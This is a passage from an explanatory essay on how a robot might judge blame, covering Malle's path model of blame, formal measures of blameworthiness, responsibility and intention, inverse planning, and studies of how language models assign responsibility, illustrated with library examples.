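| "A patient needed instructions." | Reasons | Whether the library knows her as a doctor on call |
| "The librarian said calls were fine today." | Obligation | The librarian's answer |
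| "The mute switch is broken." | Capacity | Whether the switch works, if she agrees to show it |

A reason justifies an act only if the community accepts that reason. Malle gives the example of a father who hurts his daughter while plucking sea urchin spines out of her foot to prevent an infection. Other reasons, such as revenge or wanting money for drugs, increase the blame. A reason may also justify only part of what someone did. A doctor's emergency justifies answering the phone at her desk, but it may not justify ten minutes of loud conversation if the lobby is a few steps away.

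Obligation depends heavily on a person's role. Malle and colleagues cite research in which people expected more of those higher up in a hierarchy and blamed them more when something went wrong. By that standard, a head librarian deserves more blame than a first-time visitor for letting a phone ring. Malle and colleagues admit that direct evidence about obligation is sparse, because most experiments use stories in which the agent obviously ought to have prevented the harm.

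Judging a person's capacity means imagining what they could have done instead, which makes it easy to find fault. In one experiment, people blamed a driver more for a freak accident when the story drew attention to the option of putting on seat belts.

The same thing can happen to victims. Malle and colleagues cite a study of rape cases in which people who focused on what the victim could have done differently thought the crime more preventable and blamed her more. Niemi and Young (2014) suggest in *Blaming the Victim in the Case of Rape* that such cases may be exceptions to standard models of blame, because the path model describes how people blame those who violate norms. A robot could make the same mistake with a woman whose bag a thief takes from her chair, because she could have kept it on her lap. The robot should not blame her, since she had no obligation to keep it there and it was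 the thief who broke a norm.

People differ in how much weight they give to mitigating facts. Voiklis and Malle's *Moral Cognition and its Basis in Social Cognition and Social Regulation* cites a study in which circuit judges adjusted their blame for such facts twice as strongly as students did. A robot that learned from students' ratings would be harsher than one that learned from judges'. The paper also reports that people disapprove of overly intense criticism of mild violations but are more tolerant of criticism that is too weak. A robot that can't check whether an excuse is true should therefore lean towards accepting it.

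### How people search for facts and revise their judgments

The path model predicts that people who have incomplete information about a violation will want to know about causation first, then intention, then anything later in the path. Steve Guglielmo and Malle tested this by studying what information people look for. According to Malle's review, people usually go from causation to intention and then to either reasons or preventability, as the model predicts.

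This is good evidence about what people ask but weaker evidence about what they think. Someone may ask whether a person acted intentionally because she has already decided to blame him and wants support for that decision. Two of the model's creators also ran much of the research on it. Malle and colleagues cite independent studies of injustice and of broken trust between romantic partners. In these studies, causation, intention, justification and preventability affected judgments much as the model predicts, but each study covered only part of the path.

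Andrew Monroe and Malle studied how people update blame judgments when they receive new facts. Participants took about 2.5 seconds to update a judgment, and changed it systematically according to what they had learned. A later study looked for anchoring, the common tendency to stay too close to a first estimate, and found no discernible sign of it. A robot should also be able to revise its first judgment. It should store its answer to each question separately, so that when someone shows it that the mute switch was broken, it can change its answer about capacity without changing the others.

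Experiments by Fiery Cushman and others separate what a person intended from what happened. They vary whether the intention was neutral or bad, and independently whether the outcome was. This produces four kinds of case, which people consistently put in the same order, from least to most wrong or blameworthy:

| | Intention | Outcome | Library example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No violation | Neutral | Neutral | A silenced phone stays silent |
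| Accident | Neutral | Bad | A forgotten phone rings |
| Attempt | Bad | Neutral | Someone sets an alarm to annoy the readers, but the battery dies |
| Intentional violation | Bad | Bad | The alarm goes off |

People judge the failed attempt more harshly than the accident, but a robot that starts from reported events would miss the attempt. Its norm monitor would report the accident with the forgotten phone, but not the attempt with the dead phone, because that phone made no noise. To assign blame as people do, the robot would also need norms against trying to disturb readers, and evidence of such attempts.

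Outcomes affect blame more than they affect judgments of wrongness. This may be partly because researchers usually ask how wrong the behaviour was but how much blame the person deserves. Malle argues that this difference in wording reflects how people normally use the two concepts. He also suggests that blame has to depend on outcomes because communities use it to discourage carelessness. On that view, it makes sense to blame the reader whose phone rings even if the reader beside her was just as forgetful but got no calls.

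### Does the wish to blame come first?

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012), in *Moral, Cognitive, and Social*, distinguish "blame-late" theories, in which people work out what someone was thinking before they blame, from "blame-early" theories, in which they blame first. The best-known blame-early theory is the psychologist Mark Alicke's culpable control model. In this model, people evaluate an event immediately, and this evaluation influences how they judge causes and mental states. It may also lead them to blame someone directly and look for supporting facts afterwards.

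Suppose a librarian dislikes a regular visitor who is rude to the staff, and his phone rings because he forgot to silence it. Alicke would expect her dislike to make her more likely to believe that he left it on deliberately, while she would give the benefit of the doubt to someone else who forgot in the same way.

The evidence for this is mostly indirect. In typical experiments, participants who read about a worse outcome or a less likeable person see the person as more of a cause or blame them more. Malle replies that outcomes have only weak effects on blame and that information about character may be relevant. If a customer is known to be dishonest, for example, people can reasonably think it more likely that she took a shirt on purpose. Most of the experiments didn't measure such inferences, so their results fit both theories. Malle says the best test would measure people's first reactions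 separately from blame and then track how each later judgment develops. Researchers also disagree about the role of emotion in those first reactions.

Another reply is that communities keep bias in check. People accept "It's just wrong, I can't tell you why", but not "He deserves blame, but I can't tell you why". *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped* describes the path model as a list of the evidence that communities expect from anyone who blames someone. If the librarian accuses the rude visitor, others can ask how she knows that he acted deliberately. But these questions may correct a biased accusation without preventing the bias. Voiklis and Malle acknowledge that no one has directly tested whether the demand for evidence improves people's judgments, and that people may not demand fair treatment for members of groups they dislike.

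Spellman raises a different objection in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*. She argues that blame, causal reasoning and thoughts about what might have happened may influence one another over several rounds. Someone who notices that a reader could easily have silenced her phone may then see her as more of a cause of the noise. The path model allows people to skip steps, but it doesn't allow their answer to question 5 to change their answer to question 1.

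Alicke may well be right about many people, but that is not a reason to build a robot the same way. A designer can make the robot answer the factual questions before it calculates any blame. This works only if the answers are neutral, which is another reason for the vision program to avoid words like "stole". If the robot learned from people's ratings of blame, it could also pick up their bias against unlikeable people.

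### Are bad side effects intentional?

In Knobe's best-known example, the chairman of a company approves a new programme to increase profits. He knows that it will harm the environment but doesn't care either way. Most people say that he harmed the environment intentionally. When the story is changed only so that the programme will help the environment, most people say that he did not help it intentionally, even though he cares just as little.

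This result, known as the Knobe effect, is a problem for the path model, which assumes that people use intentionality to judge how bad someone's conduct was, not the reverse. *Intentional action in folk psychology* (Knobe, 2003) reports four experiments in which the moral quality of a behaviour likewise strongly influenced whether people called it intentional. After ruling out several other explanations, Knobe concluded that good and bad are part of the concept of intentional action.

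One reply is that a yes-or-no question gives people too few options. The chairman harmed the environment knowingly, and someone who thinks this matters may answer "yes" to "intentionally" because "no" would seem to excuse him. Voiklis and Malle cite research in which people distinguished between breaking a norm willingly, knowingly, intentionally and purposefully. The lack of options could explain the answers about harm, but probably not everything, because Knobe's finding covers more than side effects.

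In *The Folk Concepts of Intention and Intentional Action*, Knobe and Burra (2006) also distinguish having an intention from acting intentionally. Whether people think someone had an intention seems to depend on that person's state of mind, but whether they say the person acted intentionally depends partly on whether the act was good or bad. A robot should therefore store a person's aims and what the person knew, instead of a single "intentional" label.

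The reader on the phone is like the chairman. She knows that her call disturbs people, but that isn't why she is talking. If the robot classifies the disturbance as intentional, it asks about her reasons, and chatting with a friend doesn't justify it. If it classifies the disturbance as unintentional, it checks whether she should and could have prevented it, which she could have done by going outside. She deserves considerable blame either way, provided the robot remembers that she knew about the disturbance.

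### Turning the path into yes-or-no questions

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) turned part of the path model into a questionnaire. Their 199 American participants acted as mock jurors in cases where generative AI had played a part in an accident. Each participant read two of four stories. For the victim, the user of the AI and the company that provided it, participants answered yes-or-no questions about whether that party caused the harm, intended it, should have prevented it and could have done so. They then assigned each party a percentage of the fault.

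Nguyen and colleagues used the yes-or-no answers to give each party a rank:

| Rank | Answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | Did not cause the harm |
| 1 | Caused it unintentionally, with neither an obligation nor the capacity to prevent it |
| 2 | Caused it unintentionally, with one of the two |
| 3 | Caused it unintentionally, with both |
| 4 | Caused it intentionally |

They predicted that a higher-ranked party would receive at least as much fault as a lower-ranked one, and that parties with equal ranks would receive shares within 10 percentage points of each other. The first prediction held in about 79 percent of cases, but both held in only about 45 percent.

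Dropping a requirement can only raise the figure, so Nguyen and colleagues also compared the results for pairs of parties with a random assignment of the shares. The higher-ranked party received at least as much fault as the other in 84 percent of pairs, against 57.6 percent at random. Parties with identical answers received similar shares in 37.3 percent of pairs, against 26.9 percent at random. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the results score 0.62 for predicting which party is more at fault and 0.14 for predicting when two parties are equally at fault.

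In one of the stories, two people with the same rank received different shares of the fault. A man with a kidney condition asks a friend for help losing weight. The friend passes on a diet from an AI system and suggests a weekly fast, which damages the man's kidneys. The man had never mentioned his condition and ignored a warning to see a doctor. The story is designed so that both men caused the harm without intending it, and both should and could have prevented it, so both have rank 3. Yet participants gave the victim 64.3 percent of the fault on average, leaving at most 35.7 percent for his friend. Only the victim knew about the kidney condition, and the yes-or-no answers don't record that difference.

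The ranks also differ from the path model of Malle and colleagues, in which someone who could have prevented a harm but had no obligation to is blameless. Here that person has rank 2. In another story, a husband pays $100,000 to a scammer who plays him a fake recording of his kidnapped wife. He could have phoned her first but had no special duty to, and Nguyen and colleagues wrote the story to imply that the couple was 20 percent at fault. They were studying legal fault, which can reduce a careless victim's compensation, so a robot that judges moral blame shouldn't copy this.

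The ranks also leave out the question about reasons (question 3), because all four stories concern accidents. In a library, they would place a doctor who takes an emergency call higher in blame than someone who carelessly lets her phone ring. A designer would have to restore question 3 before using the ranks on intentional acts.

The main advantage of yes-or-no questions is that people can check the answers. Participants' own answers were better predictors of how they divided the fault than other participants' answers about the same stories, so some disagreements about fault seem to come from disagreements about particular factors. A visitor who thinks the robot has judged her unfairly could find and dispute its answer that she could have seen the sign. But the questions were much easier for the mock jurors than they would be for a robot, because each came with a one-line description that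 practically gave the answer, such as that the wife's phone was on all day. The participants also answered every question, so the results can't show whether the path model has the right order.

A language model might be able to answer such questions from a description of the scene. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 7,639 questions about how much responsibility or blame people deserve, with answers ranging from "no" to "high". In one case, a general orders an artillery strike on either of two abandoned buildings, unaware that there are workers in one of them. The platoon leader knows about the workers but chooses that building, and a soldier who also knows carries out the order. A robot following the path could treat the order as the soldier's reason for firing or as a limit on his capacity to refuse, and the two may lead to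 different amounts of blame. Yu and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by recording separately whether each person acted voluntarily.

The models agreed only partly with human judgments, although larger models did better. Even this agreement is less impressive because Yu and colleagues kept only the questions on which two psychology experts had independently given the same answer. They also found signs of factors such as intention and obligation in the models' internal states. When they changed these states, the models' judgments moved in the direction that theories of blame predict. This suggests that the models use some of the same factors as people, but not that they consider them in any particular order or have good evidence for them. A designer who uses a language model should therefore have it answer each question on the path separately and cite its evidence, then have the robot's own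 program combine the answers.

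## Calculating intention and degree of blame

A robot needs numbers to combine the answers to the path model's questions into one judgment. Researchers have proposed several ways to calculate them, most of which compare the outcome of a person's action with what would have happened if that person had acted differently. The robot therefore needs a model of what causes what.

### What would have happened otherwise

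Suppose a visitor rushes past a display shelf in the library, and a vase falls off and breaks. A causal model represents this with variables and equations for how they depend on each other. Two variables are enough here. Rush is 1 if she rushes and 0 if she walks. Break is 1 if the vase breaks and 0 if it doesn't. The equation Break = Rush means that the vase breaks if and only if she rushes.

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. To evaluate "the vase would have survived if she had walked", the program sets Rush to 0, keeps the equation unchanged and recalculates Break. The result is 0, so the claim is true in this model.

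Real outcomes are less predictable, so the model must also include background conditions, such as how close the vase stands to the edge. Suppose that in 5 percent of possible conditions the vase falls whether she rushes or walks, in 25 percent it falls only if she rushes, and in 70 percent it stays put either way. The probability that the vase breaks is then 0.30 if she rushes and 0.05 if she walks.

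A robot that has only watched visitors can predict that things break more often when people rush. To predict what would happen if the staff made everyone walk, it must also know that rushing causes the breakages. To judge whether a vase that a visitor broke while rushing would have survived if she had walked, it needs the equations that determine whether the vase breaks, as Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*. It must also take into account that the vase broke, which rules out the 70 percent of conditions in which the vase stays put when she rushes. In the remaining 30 percent the vase breaks, and walking would have saved it in 25 of those 30 percentage points, so the chance that walking would have saved it is 25/30, or about 83 percent.

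Checking whether the result would have happened without the act gives the wrong answer when something else would have caused the same result. In a standard example, Suzy shatters a bottle with a rock while Billy waits to throw his if she doesn't. Her throw broke the bottle, even though it would have broken without her. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl deal with this by letting the program hold some facts fixed. If the program removes Suzy's throw but keeps the fact that Billy didn't throw, the bottle stays intact, so her throw counts as a cause.

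Someone can also break a rule just before a harm without causing it. *Program Actions as Actual Causes* (Datta, Garg and colleagues, 2015) takes an example from the film *Flight*, in which a pilot drinks and takes cocaine before his plane goes into a dive. The plane dived because the maintenance staff had not replaced a part. Likewise, if the visitor was carrying a forbidden cup of coffee when the vase fell, the robot should record the coffee as a violation but not as a cause of the vase breaking.

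### The degree of blameworthiness

Halpern and the cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner, in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from how much an act raised the chance of an outcome compared with an alternative. They then reduce the result if the alternative would have cost the person more:

degree of blameworthiness = (chance with the act − chance with the alternative) × (N − extra cost of the alternative) ÷ N

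If the alternative would have made the outcome more likely, the degree is 0. If the alternative would have cost no more than the act, the degree is not reduced. N is a cost scale and must be larger than the cost of any action the person could have taken.

Suppose walking would have been 2 units worse for the visitor than rushing, because she was late. With N at 10, her degree of blameworthiness for the broken vase is (0.30 − 0.05) × (10 − 2) ÷ 10 = 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20.

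The reduction prevents some absurd verdicts. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Bob's inaction raised the chance of Tom's death from 0 to 1, but people don't normally blame someone for refusing to die. The choice of N determines how much such costs count:

| Cost scale N | Reduction factor | Degree of blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|
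| 2.5 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.245 |

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect N to depend on the situation and call the size of the reduction somewhat subjective. In effect, N measures how much trouble a community expects people to take to avoid a harm. The library's staff, or a sample of its visitors, should therefore set N for each kind of harm before any incident occurs. If the robot or its manufacturer could choose N afterwards, it could make the visitor's degree of blame almost anything between 0 and 0.25.

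When there are several alternatives, the formula uses the one that gives the highest degree of blame. Suppose the visitor could also have avoided the shelf by taking a detour that cost 6 units more than rushing. With N at 10, the detour gives 0.30 × 0.4 = 0.12, so she is still blamed for not walking. With N at 100, it gives 0.30 × 0.94 = 0.282, which is higher than the 0.245 for walking. The cost scale therefore affects both how much the robot blames her and what it should tell her she ought to have done.

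The robot also has to decide whose probabilities to use. A drunk driver may sincerely believe he is unlikely to hit anyone, and a doctor may prescribe a dangerous drug because he was too lazy to read the warnings. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use the probabilities these people should have had. So the visitor isn't excused for not noticing the vase if anyone paying attention would have seen it. The formula can't determine what she should have noticed, so the designer has to supply a standard of reasonable care.

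The degree of blame is the same whether or not the vase breaks, because it depends only on chances before the act. People consider outcomes when they assign blame, so a robot would have to check separately that the visitor caused some damage. The degree also doesn't depend on how bad the outcome is. Knocking over a vase and knocking over a child on a ladder get the same degree if the probabilities and costs are the same. A larger N can't fix this, because the degree can never exceed the difference in probability.

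Under the formula, a person can deserve no blame even for something she did on purpose. In a well-known philosophical example, Jones poisons Smith, unaware that Black would otherwise have made him shoot Smith. If Black was certain to succeed, nothing Jones did could have changed Smith's chances, so Jones's degree of blameworthiness is 0. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this result and reply that in realistic cases nobody is certain to succeed. But even a backup plan with a 90 percent chance of success would reduce Jones's degree to 0.1 if he lost nothing by choosing the alternative, which seems far too low for a deliberate poisoner.

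### Dividing responsibility in a group

The same feature causes a problem with groups. If many fishermen each justifiably expect the others to overfish, one of them holding back would hardly improve the chance of saving the fish stocks. Each fisherman then has a low degree of blameworthiness, although together they cause the stocks to collapse. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest treating the fishermen as a single agent, whose degree of blameworthiness would be close to 1, and then dividing the blame among them. They think an earlier measure by Halpern and Hana Chockler could help divide it.

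Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a person's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1 ÷ (k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that person's act. In a 6–5 vote, each of the six winning voters has a responsibility of 1, because any of them could have reversed the result. In an 11–0 vote, five others would have to switch before any one voter could reverse the result, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6.

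Suppose the library has a noise alarm that goes off when at least three people talk, and five friends are talking. Two of them would have to go quiet before any one of the others could stop the alarm by going quiet too, so each has a responsibility of 1/3. Under the later formula, each friend's blameworthiness would be 0 if she was sure that the other four would talk anyway. A responsibility of 1/3 seems closer to how most librarians would judge it.

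Chockler and Halpern define blame as the responsibility a person could expect to have, given what she knew or should have known before acting. They illustrate this with ten marksmen who fire at a prisoner. Only one rifle has live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman with that rifle has a responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

These measures deliberately omit intentions and the alternatives a person had, so a visitor who smashes a vase to annoy the staff can have the same responsibility as one who trips into it. Within those limits, some evidence suggests that the approach matches human judgment. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research on how people explain events, describes a study in which groups played a triangle-counting game. A modified version of Chockler and Halpern's model predicted people's judgments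 of responsibility better than a simple counterfactual model or one based on how far each player's answer was from the correct number.

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows for uncertainty about what other agents will do. It divides responsibility with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each member adds to every possible coalition. To calculate what a coalition contributes, the program assumes that everyone outside it does their best to prevent the outcome. In one example, an agent with a 0.8 chance of being able to stop the outcome bears more responsibility than one with a 0.4 chance. This method suits a library where a guard could have quietened the friends more easily than another reader could.

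### Telling an aim from a side effect

Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, a person intends an action if she has more than one option and expects none of the others to be better for her. A person who has a seizure doesn't intend it, because she can't do anything else.

To find out which outcomes she intended, the program holds an outcome fixed at the value her action would give it. If some other action then becomes at least as good for her, she was acting to bring that outcome about. Consider the reader who takes a call in the reading room. Suppose her friend's news is worth 5 to her, disturbing the other readers is worth −1 because she would rather not, and the alternative is to decline the call:

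| What the program holds fixed | Value of answering | Value of declining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 − 1 = 4 | 0 |
| She gets the news either way | 4 | 5 |
| The readers are disturbed either way | 4 | −1 |

Suppose a woman answers a phone call that brings her news, knowing that it will disturb people reading nearby. If she would get the news without answering, she would decline the call, so she answered in order to get the news. If the readers would be disturbed even without the call, she would still answer, so the disturbance is a side effect that she foresaw but didn't intend.

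This simple test fails when someone has two aims and either would be enough reason to act. In another of their examples, Louis plants a bomb because he wants both people at a table dead. He would still plant it if one of them were going to die anyway, so testing each death separately suggests that he intended neither. The full definition therefore uses the smallest set of outcomes that, when held fixed together, removes the reason to act. Here the set contains both deaths, so Louis intended both.

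A further step is to distinguish intending to affect something from intending what actually happened. A surgeon who performs a risky operation intends to affect whether the patient lives. If the patient dies, the surgeon didn't intend the death, because he was aiming for the best of the outcomes he thought possible.

The verdict on intention can depend on how the designer chooses the model's variables. In one version of the trolley problem, a bystander can divert a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop before it reaches five others. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the bystander intended the collision but not the death. If a single variable covers both, she intended the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that the single variable is appropriate if the bystander can't imagine hitting the man without killing him.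 A robot would need to know how she thought about the situation to choose between the two models.

The definition also conflicts with most people's judgement that Knobe's chairman harmed the environment intentionally. He would have approved his programme even if it had done no harm, so under the definition he didn't intend the harm. The formula identifies only his aims, so a robot would still need a separate record of what he knew.

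### Inferring intention from behaviour

In the phone example, the robot already had numbers for what the reader wanted. In practice it would have to infer them from her behaviour. One method is inverse planning, in which a program assumes that people choose actions that serve their goals and works backwards from the actions to the goals.

Suppose a phone rings and the robot considers the owner equally likely to want to stop the noise or to talk. She answers and is still talking a minute later. If someone who only wants to stop the noise has a 5 percent chance of doing this, and someone who wants to talk has a 60 percent chance, the probability that she wants to talk rises from 50 to about 92 percent.

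Earlier programs inferred beliefs and desires this way. *Inference of intention and permissibility in moral decision making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) added intentions. Its program uses influence diagrams, graphs that connect a person's decisions to chance events and to what the person values. To infer whether the person intended an outcome, the program checks whether they would have acted differently if their action had no effect on that outcome, much like the test with the phone call. The program accounted for people's judgments of intention and moral permissibility in classic and new trolley problems. For example, people were more willing to accept diverting the trolley when this saved more people or when it saved the agent's brother.

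Trolley problems are an easy test in one respect, because the story states every option and its result. In a library, the robot would have to work out what options the phone's owner had. It could also mistake forgetfulness for intent. If wanting to annoy people is the only goal on its list that explains leaving a phone on, the robot will infer through inverse planning that this was her goal, so the list of explanations has to include forgetting.

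### The intention quotient

Investigators can learn more about a machine than about a stranger, because they can examine how it makes decisions. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, use this to look for evidence that a machine acted to bring about an event. They represent its surroundings as a Markov decision process. A program calculates the probability of the event under the machine's own policy, and the lowest and highest probabilities that any policy could produce. It then calculates two numbers:

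- intention quotient = (probability under its own policy − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest)
- scope of agency = highest − lowest

The quotient measures how close the machine came to making the event as likely as it could, and the scope of agency measures how much influence the machine had.

Suppose a delivery robot, rather than a visitor, rushed past the vase, with a 0.30 chance of breaking it. The lowest possible chance was 0.05, at walking pace, and the highest was 1, if it drove into the shelf. The quotient is 0.25 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.26, and the scope is 0.95. In their case study, Cano Córdoba and colleagues counted a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intentional behaviour and one of at most 0.25 as evidence against it, provided that the scope was at least 0.5. The robot's quotient is just above the lower threshold, so the evidence is inconclusive.

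The quotient and scope depend heavily on which policies the investigator compares. If she excludes driving into the shelf as unrealistic, rushing becomes the most dangerous policy left and the quotient rises to 1. But the scope falls to 0.25, which is too low to support a finding of intention.

In the case study, a simulated car hit a pedestrian on a slippery road after a parked truck had blocked its view. The quotient was 0.73, but the scope was only 0.18, because the car had little chance to affect what happened. The program then generated similar scenarios by varying the slipperiness, the view and the pedestrian's caution. Across 21 scenarios, including the original, the average quotient was 0.84 and the scope reached about 0.50. Cano Córdoba and colleagues took this as evidence that the car hit the pedestrian intentionally. The model had about 120,000 states, and the calculation took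 just over five minutes on an ordinary computer. A second driving program scored 0.14, which is evidence against intention, and the result for a third was still inconclusive, at 0.53, after 100 scenarios.

Most of this evidence comes from crashes that didn't happen, so it concerns how the car generally drives at least as much as what it did that day. A high quotient also doesn't distinguish an aim from a side effect. A car designed only to arrive quickly might drive in almost the most dangerous way possible without aiming to hit anyone. Cano Córdoba and colleagues say their method provides only incomplete evidence of intention, partly because it has no access to the machine's beliefs.

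Testing the program could help show whether a robot intended the harm it caused. In *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (2023), investigators define alternative scenarios and check what a decision algorithm would have tried to do in each. They could check whether the delivery robot would still have rushed if someone had bolted the vase to the shelf. If so, breaking the vase wasn't its aim.

### Programs with explicit rules

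*Modeling Social Causality and Responsibility Judgment in Multi-Agent Interactions* (Mao and Gratch, 2012) describes a program that reasons about blame using explicit rules, based on psychological theories of how people attribute responsibility. The program combines knowledge of what actions cause with evidence from what people do and say to each other. For example, if a soldier objects to an order but then obeys it, the program can infer that he foresaw the result, didn't want it and acted under coercion. It then assigns more of the responsibility to the officer who gave the order. Mao and Gratch compared the program's conclusions with people's judgments, including judgments of different versions of a story about a firing squad.

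Emmett Tomai and Kenneth Forbus built a related system that treats blame as a quantity that rises or falls with factors such as intention and coercion. It predicts who deserves more blame without assigning exact numbers. They tested it on stories and human ratings from Mao's earlier research, so their results show that a different method can account for those ratings, but they don't show that it works in new situations.

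In both systems, a person can follow each step from the evidence to the verdict, but somebody has to write the rules and the causal knowledge. *Computational Approaches to Morality* (2023) notes that less computational work has been done on moral judgments than on moral decisions, partly because judging others requires causal and counterfactual reasoning and an understanding of other minds.

### Language models as judges of responsibility

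A language model can judge responsibility without hand-written rules, but it may weigh the facts differently from people. Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues tested this in *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions* (2025), using a fictional game show in which two contestants try to lift a box. Each contestant's strength is the most force they can exert, and their effort is the share of that strength they use. They lift the box if their combined force at least equals its weight.

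Suppose two contestants try to lift a box together, and the box weighs 5. One has a strength of 8 and makes a 25 percent effort, and the other has a strength of 2 and makes a 100 percent effort. Each exerts a force of 2, so they fail. They are equally to blame if blame depends on force, but the stronger contestant is more to blame if it depends on effort. He is also more to blame if it depends on what each could have done, because they would have lifted the box if he had raised his effort to 37.5 percent, while his partner was already making a full effort.

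People generally blame the stronger contestant more in such cases. The human data came from Xiang, Landy and colleagues (2023), in *Actual and counterfactual effort contribute to responsibility attributions in collaborative tasks*. A formula that averages actual effort with what both contestants could have done predicted people's judgments very well, with correlations of 0.92 for failures and 0.90 for successes. The three language models instead gave the two contestants similar blame when their forces were equal. Across 55 scenarios, force explained the models' answers best:

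| Model | Blame: correlation with force | Blame: correlation with people | Credit: correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.35 | −0.11 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.90 |

In the last column, the models' judgments about who deserves credit for a success match people's well, even though the models' judgments depend mainly on force and people consider effort. A designer who tested only successes would probably miss this difference and have the robot use the models to assign blame.

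*Actual or counterfactual?*, a second paper by Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues, tested ten models from three companies on the task. Larger models generally came closer to human judgments of failures, but force still best explained the judgments of most models. This is a problem for the last question of the path model, whether the person could have prevented the event, because a model that relies mainly on what people did gives too little weight to what they could have done.

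These results are limited evidence about robots because all the models are now old and nobody in the game broke a norm or meant any harm. Yu and colleagues found signs that other language models represent intention and obligation, which suggests that the problem may be less that models lack these concepts than that they give them the wrong weight. Xiang and colleagues suggest stressing the importance of effort in the instructions, but they didn't test this. It would be more reliable to have the language model estimate each person's strength and effort, and have an ordinary program calculate whether trying harder would have changed the result.

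### What each method needs and leaves out

| Method | What it needs | Computing cost | Fit with human judgments | Steps of the path model it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of blameworthiness | Probabilities and costs of each option | Low | Checked on puzzle cases | Intention, reasons, obligation |
| Formal intention | The person's options, beliefs and values | Low with few outcomes, otherwise high | Checked on puzzle cases, but differs for the chairman | Cause, obligation, capacity |
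| Chockler and Halpern's responsibility | A causal model | High for large models | A modified version did better than two rivals in a group game | Intention, reasons, obligation, capacity |
| Inverse planning | Observed actions and a list of possible goals | Grows with the number of goals and plans | Good on trolley problems | Cause, obligation, capacity |
| Intention quotient | A full model of the surroundings and the agent's policy | Minutes in the case study | Not compared with people | Cause, reasons, obligation |
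| Explicit rules | Hand-written rules and causal knowledge | Low for short stories | Compared with ratings of a few stories | Most justifying reasons, the duty to prevent accidents |
| Language model | A description of the event | One run of the model per question | Good for credit, weaker for blame | None necessarily, but gives capacity too little weight |

The formulas leave out obligation more often than any other step. Suppose another reader saw the vase wobbling and could have steadied it with no effort or risk. The formula for blameworthiness gives her a high degree of blame, possibly higher than that of the visitor who rushed. Under the path model, she deserves no blame unless she had a duty to step in. A robot can check its stored norms for such a duty, and should calculate the degree of blame only for people whom a norm required to prevent the damage.

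Reasons are harder to add because the methods that identify a person's aims don't judge whether the community accepts those aims. The robot also needs norms about which reasons justify a call in the reading room, and it has to check them before it calculates any costs. If it only counted the danger to a patient as a cost of declining an emergency call, a doctor who took the call would be less blameworthy for the noise, but a gambler who would lose a fortune by missing a call would get the same reduction if his cost were as high.

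## Judging blame with and without emotion

The programs and formulas that calculate blame have no emotions, but people often react emotionally when they see someone break a norm. A librarian who sees a visitor tear a map out of an atlas, for example, will probably be angry. A designer who leaves emotion out of a robot needs to know what that anger contributes to the librarian's judgment.

### Four roles for emotion

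Her anger could do any of these things:

- It could alert her. She feels a jolt, looks up, and starts to work out what happened and who did it.
- It could bias her. Because she is angry, she is quicker to believe that he did it on purpose and slower to accept that the page was already loose, as Alicke's account of blame would predict.
- It could be part of the judgment. On this view, judging that he did wrong consists partly in feeling angry with him, or being disposed to.
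- It could be necessary for expressing the judgment. If she told him off in the voice she uses to announce closing time, people might conclude that she didn't mind.

Whether a robot needs emotion to judge blame depends on what emotion does. If emotion alerts people to violations, a norm monitor can do that for a robot. If it biases judgment, most designers would be glad to avoid it. But if emotion is part of the judgment, a robot without it can't judge anyone, however accurate its calculations. If emotion matters only for expressing blame, the robot just needs a suitable way of speaking.

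Emotion may not be what alerts people to a norm violation. In his 2021 review, Malle distinguishes evaluating something as bad from having a feeling about it. People report that an event is bad faster than they report what they feel, and the earliest brain responses linked to evaluation seem to come before those linked to emotional arousal. The first finding is weak evidence, because someone may feel angry before she can say so, but the second doesn't depend on what people report.

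### The argument for leaving emotion out

Malle and Scheutz argue that a robot's lack of emotion would matter little for its moral judgments. Their argument has three premises:

1. People can make moral judgments without much emotion, and no compelling evidence shows that emotion is necessary for these judgments or part of them.
2. A good judge responds to the critical information, such as how severe the violation was, who caused it and whether it was intentional.
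3. A robot can approximate people's sensitivity to this information without feeling anything.

Malle and Scheutz treat the demand for empathy the same way. They discuss LaChat, who held that a robot needs to feel other people's pain to make moral decisions. They reply that feeling others' pain isn't enough, because someone can feel it and still act immorally. If a robot reliably minimised people's pain by carefully considering their situation and emotional states, few would insist that it wasn't acting morally.

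The third premise is a prediction, and existing programs match human blame only in part. The first premise supports the conclusion less directly than it seems to, because even if people needed emotion to consider someone's intentions, a robot might consider them with a formula. The conclusion would be seriously weakened only if emotion were part of moral judgment itself. Still, if people with weak or altered emotions judge badly, a designer should find out which information they neglect, because a robot might neglect it too.

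### Disgust and harsher judgments

Psychologists have often used disgust to test whether emotion influences judgment, because a bad smell can disgust people even when nobody has broken a norm. Anger, by contrast, usually includes the thought that someone did wrong. If a smell makes people judge a theft more harshly, the feeling itself must be affecting their judgment.

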